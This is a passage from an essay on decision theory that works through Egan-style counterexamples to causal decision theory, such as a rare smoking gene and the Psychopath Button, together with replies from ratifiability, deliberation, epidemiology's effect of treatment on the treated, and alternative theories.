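| Don't have it | 1,999 people, 20 cancers | 3,996,001 people, 39,960 cancers |
| Everyone | 3,999 people, 2,000 cancers (50%) | 3,996,001 people, 39,960 cancers (1%) |

As before, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer $1,000,000. If q is the agent's probability that she has the gene, then smoking has an expected cost of:

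q × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 × q

At the prior probability of one in 2,000, the expected cost is $490. Smoking is therefore better by $510, and CDT recommends it. But someone who treats her choice as evidence will think she is about 50% likely to have the gene if she finds herself smoking. The expected cost is then $490,000, so EDT recommends abstaining.

The gene has to be rare for the theories to disagree. One of the post's readers objected that even a causal decision theorist should see that smoking might give her cancer. She should, but $490 isn't enough to put her off. If more than one person in 980 had the gene, the expected cost would exceed $1,000 and CDT would also tell her to abstain. In general, let b be what the agent gains from the act and L what she loses by it if the hidden cause is present. The recipe makes trouble for CDT when:

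P(cause) < b / L < P(cause | act)

So it can't turn every counterexample to EDT into one to CDT, as the post acknowledges, but a critic can usually make the conversion work by adjusting the payoffs or how often the cause occurs.

### Why the recipe doesn't prove too much

Egan's method can produce counterexamples to CDT on demand, but it isn't a fully general counterargument, because the same argument fails against some other theories. EDT, for example, already recommends that Mary not shoot and that the smoker abstain. The argument works against CDT because CDT ignores the evidence an act provides about its own effects, and it would work against any other theory that does the same.

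Avoiding the act would avoid the harm. Of the 2,000 carriers in the table, 1,980 get cancer, but only about 20 would get it if they all abstained. In the story about a lesion that makes people follow a theory, by contrast, no choice would have saved anyone. Causal decision theorists say that two-boxers had no better option, but they can't say the same of the smokers, because smoking is the cause of these cancers by CDT's own standards.

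However, the argument doesn't show that CDT's followers do badly as a group. If everyone followed CDT and acted on the prior probability, everyone would smoke. Only one smoker in 2,000 would have the gene, and people would be $510 better off on average than if they all abstained. An experimenter who made randomly chosen people smoke would find the same average gain. The case counts against CDT only if the agent has reason to think her own choice to smoke would be evidence that she has the gene.

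Whether she does depends on how the gene makes people smoke, as it did in the ordinary lesion. If it works only through a craving, she can notice the craving, become more confident that she has the gene, and abstain, as CDT then advises. A commenter on the post made roughly this point when he proposed adding a node for urges to the causal graph. If the gene works by making people follow CDT, an agent who knows she follows CDT can use that fact in the same way. The tickle defence therefore protects CDT from Egan's cases just as it protects EDT from the smoking lesion, so a causal decision theorist who relies on it can't also insist that the ordinary lesion refutes EDT. But if imperfect self-knowledge is enough to make the ordinary lesion a problem for EDT, it is also enough to make the rare gene a problem for CDT.

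Ahmed (2010), though a defender of EDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, neither do Egan's. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether or not the opaque box is full, whereas in Egan's smoking case, whether smoking is better depends on whether the agent has the gene. Someone can therefore take both boxes because that is better under every hypothesis and still hold that Paul shouldn't press the button.

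A causal decision theorist can also accept the advice to smoke. When the agent chooses, all her evidence suggests that she almost certainly doesn't have the gene. Only smoking would give her evidence that she does, and she hasn't smoked. But she already knows that smoking would give her this evidence too late to act on it, and it is hard to see why she should ignore that.

### Updating during deliberation

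James Joyce gives a better defence of CDT. He holds that an agent should act on CDT's calculation only after taking into account everything she can learn while deliberating. If Paul finds himself inclined to press the button, he should, like Eells's deliberator, treat that inclination as evidence. It suggests that he may be a psychopath, so he should recalculate before acting. His first calculation was correct given his beliefs at the time, but he should not act on it while he can still get relevant evidence just by deliberating.

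In the smoking example, the agent begins with a 0.1% chance of smoking, the population's rate. About half of smokers have the gene, so suppose that her probability of having it stays at half her chance of smoking as that chance rises. At first CDT favours smoking by $510, so her chance of smoking increases. When it reaches about 0.2%, her probability of having the gene is one in 980, and the expected cost is $1,000, exactly what smoking is worth to her. CDT would favour abstaining if her chance of smoking rose any further, and smoking if it fell.

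So she ends up 99.8% sure that she will abstain, which is much closer to what Egan wanted. But the two acts now have the same expected utility, so CDT permits either. If she does smoke, she will have to conclude that she has about a 50% chance of carrying the gene, so anyone who thought smoking was plainly irrational will still think it is.

Things look worse with Mary's milder payoffs. Suppose she starts with a one in seven chance of shooting and an overall probability of a hit of 80%. Her probability of a hit is 20% given that she shoots, so it must be 90% given that she doesn't. As she becomes more likely to shoot, the overall probability falls, reaching 50% when she is about 57% likely to shoot. She stops there, so she is more likely than not to do something Egan considers irrational.

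Schwarz describes how a causal agent in the button case can't settle on pressing, because by then she would think it much better not to. She can't settle on refraining either, because she would remain confident that she isn't a psychopath and could safely press. Philosophers call such decision problems unstable. Schwarz says one natural idea is that she ought to be in a state of indecision. A decision theory would then mainly recommend states of decision or indecision, rather than acts. This makes sense of the 0.2%, but an agent with a deadline may still want to know which act to choose.

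*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a 2014 counterexample by Ahmed against Joyce's approach. Death predicts which of two cities you will go to and waits for you there. For a small fee, you can let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. You have an even chance of surviving if you use the coin, and will almost certainly die if you don't. But a causal agent who deliberates until her beliefs about what she will do stop changing will think Death equally likely to be in either city. She won't pay, because each city seems to offer an even chance without the fee. The paper concludes that CDT's hypotheses about what acts would cause systematically leave out too much, and uses this to motivate FDT. Joyce's followers could reply that the coin can't improve the odds she now assigns to each city, but those odds are a poor guide to what happens to people who decide without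 the coin.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells raise a related objection, arguing that in some unstable problems with a safe option, CDT recommends a risky option when it would be rational to play it safe. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT does so only if we assume that the agent is risk-neutral. A causal decision theorist can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of the theory, or reject the intuition in favour of safety on the grounds that risk aversion is irrational. Solomon extends the argument to several other unstable cases.

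Risk aversion only partly helps with the rare gene. At the prior probability, the agent would abstain if she gave the added risk of cancer slightly more than twice the weight that expected utility gives it. But a critic can make the gene ten times rarer, and smoking ten times rarer among people without it. The agent would then need to give the risk about twenty times its usual weight, although half of smokers would still have the gene. If she also updates while deliberating, risk aversion lowers the chance of smoking at which she stops deliberating, but not to zero. If she were certain to abstain, she would be certain that she doesn't have the gene, so she would see no added risk in smoking.

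### Ratifiability

Another reply rules out choices that an agent would regret as soon as she made them. An option is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility, supposing that the agent has decided on that option. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to help EDT with Newcomb's problem, and some causal decision theorists have added it to CDT. Taking both boxes is ratifiable because, if the agent has decided on both, the opaque box is probably empty and she would only lose $1,000 by switching.

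This rules out smoking in the rare-gene case, since someone who has decided to smoke would expect to save about $489,000 by abstaining. It also rules out abstaining, since someone who has decided to abstain can be sure that she doesn't have the gene, and so would expect to gain $1,000 by smoking. A requirement to choose a ratifiable option therefore permits neither smoking nor abstaining. The same is true of Pruss's third theory, which tests each option by updating on having chosen it.

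*Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014), an article in a student philosophy journal, says that an example of Egan's refutes the original requirement. It then considers a "lexical" version, on which an agent must choose a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise follow another rule. If that rule is to maximise expected utility as EDT calculates it, the lexical version gives the right advice about smoking, shooting and pressing. But the article says this version also has a counterexample.

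Adding a third option shows how it can fail. Suppose that people with a second, very rare gene will soon die unless they take a medicine whose side effects are as bad as losing $900,000. The gene also causes its carriers to take the medicine, and nobody else takes it. Our agent can now smoke, abstain or take the medicine. If she has decided on the medicine, she must conclude that she has the second gene and that only the medicine will save her, so the medicine is ratifiable. Smoking and abstaining are still unratifiable, for the same reasons as before. The lexical rule therefore requires her to take the medicine, even though she almost certainly doesn't need it and could expect to be about $900,000 better off by abstaining.

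So being happy with a decision after making it isn't enough to make it good. The rule doesn't take into account the quality of the life in which she ratifies her choice.

### The effect of treatment on the treated

A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* thinks that epidemiologists already have the right tool for such cases. They often want to know how a treatment affected the people who actually took it, which may differ from how it would affect the whole population. They call this quantity the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT). For smoking, it is:

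ETT = E[C(s) | s] − E[C(s′) | s]

C(s) is whether a person would get cancer if someone made her smoke, and C(s′) is whether she would get it if someone made her abstain. The s after the bar restricts both averages to people who smoke of their own accord. The first term is the cancer rate among smokers, 50% in our example. The second is the rate those same people would have had if they had abstained, 1%. The ETT is therefore 49 percentage points, which at $1,000,000 a case gives the $490,000 we found earlier. The average effect on the whole population is 0.049 percentage points, or $490.

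The second term can be hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how smokers would have fared if they hadn't smoked. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain would give the average effect across all participants. To find the ETT, researchers could ask people which they would choose before assigning them, then compare the two groups among those who said they would smoke. Where such trials are impossible, the commenter warns that estimates may depend on assumptions nobody can test.

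On this diagnosis, CDT goes wrong by leaving information unused. It should calculate the effects of an act given how the agent naturally acts. The commenter doesn't think that EDT's correct answer vindicates EDT either, since EDT doesn't represent confounding at all and the numbers happen to be kind to it. Splitting EDT's comparison into two parts shows what this means:

E[C | s] − E[C | s′] = ETT + (E[C(s′) | s] − E[C(s′) | s′])

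The part in brackets is how much the cancer rates of smokers and abstainers would differ if nobody smoked. Using the simplest model of the ordinary lesion, where all carriers smoke and nobody else does, the figures in percentage points are:

| | Average effect of smoking | ETT | Difference if nobody smoked | EDT's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesion | 0 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Rare gene | 0.049 | 49 | 0 | 49 |

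In the rare gene case, EDT's comparison equals the ETT only because smokers and abstainers would have the same risk if nobody smoked. In the ordinary lesion case, EDT's comparison comes entirely from a difference in risk that smoking doesn't cause. Of these quantities, only the ETT supports the usual judgement in both cases, which is to smoke in the ordinary lesion case and abstain in the rare gene case.

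But an agent who is still deciding doesn't know whether she belongs to the treated group. If she turns out to be an abstainer, the relevant effect is the one smoking would have on abstainers. None of them has the gene, so this effect is zero and she might as well smoke. This brings back the ratifiability problem, in which each choice gives her a reason to make the other.

The proposal works if "how you naturally act" means an inclination that the smoker can notice before she chooses, and if the gene influences her choice only through that inclination. People who feel inclined to smoke should then abstain, and people who don't can safely smoke. An ordinary causal decision theorist would agree, since the inclination is evidence the smoker already has. So the epidemiologists' quantity explains why a smoker shouldn't use the average effect, but it doesn't help someone who has no evidence about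 what she will choose until she chooses.

### Theories designed for both kinds of case

Some philosophers have looked for a new theory that handles both the ordinary lesion and Egan's cases. Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory compares each act with a benchmark under each hypothesis, then weights the comparisons by the probability of the hypothesis given the act. We can take the benchmark to be the average value of the two options. If the agent has the gene, smoking is $489,500 below the benchmark, and if she doesn't, it is $500 above. Since smoking would make the gene about 50% likely, it scores about −$244,500. Abstaining would make her certain that she doesn't have the gene, so it scores −$500, and the theory recommends it. In the ordinary lesion, smoking is $500 above the benchmark either way, so the theory recommends smoking. Most people want these verdicts, but Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional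 causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, considers Rachael Briggs's and Robert Bassett's objections to the theory successful.

Mohajeri's own target is a proposal by Dorothy Edgington. She keeps the causal idea that we should judge an act by what it brings about, but uses the probability, assuming the agent performs the act, that it will bring about an outcome. Mohajeri cites Ahmed and T. L. Williamson, among others, as having accepted this as a version of CDT that gives the desired advice in both kinds of case.

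He argues that it gives the same advice as EDT. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of others get cancer in an ordinary lesion case. A long life is worth 10, a short life 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. One possible outcome of smoking is a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking doesn't shorten the life, but it does provide the pleasure, so it influences this outcome as a whole. The outcome therefore gets its full 60% weight:

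- smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5
- quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

So by Edgington's formula, the agent should quit, although Edgington thinks the agent should smoke. Edgington had reached the opposite result by considering only whether smoking causes a short life, which gave 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. Mohajeri objects that she arbitrarily picked out one component of the outcome. According to him, she replied by email that this wasn't a proper way to average the outcomes, and that she hoped there was one.

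*Egan and Agents* tries to repair EDT instead. It proposes a test for whether an agent's conditional probabilities would mislead her, as they do in the ordinary lesion case. If they would, she replaces them with fictional ones that are equal for every act, so that smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Otherwise she follows EDT as usual. The repair works only if the test can distinguish misleading correlations from useful ones without simply assuming the verdicts people already favour.

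FDT also has trouble with the Murder Lesion. If the lesion influences Mary's decision procedure, FDT holds the lesion fixed and seems to recommend shooting, just as CDT does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats the case as an alleged counterexample to FDT, and argues that FDT gives the right verdict once we specify the case correctly. The Psychopath Button looks easier for FDT. If being a psychopath partly consists in having a decision procedure that recommends pressing, then Paul's procedure can't recommend pressing without making it more likely that the button kills him.

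MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, suggests that we can make sense of people's conflicting intuitions without a new theory. On his approach, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct should take both into account. She might then reasonably smoke in the lesion case and refuse to press the button. He also argues that this approach gives new reasons to prefer causal theories to evidential ones.

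But the suggestion depends on the stakes. With the rare gene, CDT favours smoking by $510 and EDT favours abstaining by about $489,000. Someone who weighs these amounts by her confidence in each theory will abstain if she is at least about 0.1% confident in EDT. In the ordinary lesion case with the payoffs used earlier, CDT favours smoking by $1,000 and EDT favours abstaining by $979,000, so the threshold is again about 0.1%. This uncertainty can explain why people smoke in the lesion case but not in the gene case only if less is at stake for EDT in the lesion case, for example because the lesion causes a much milder disease.
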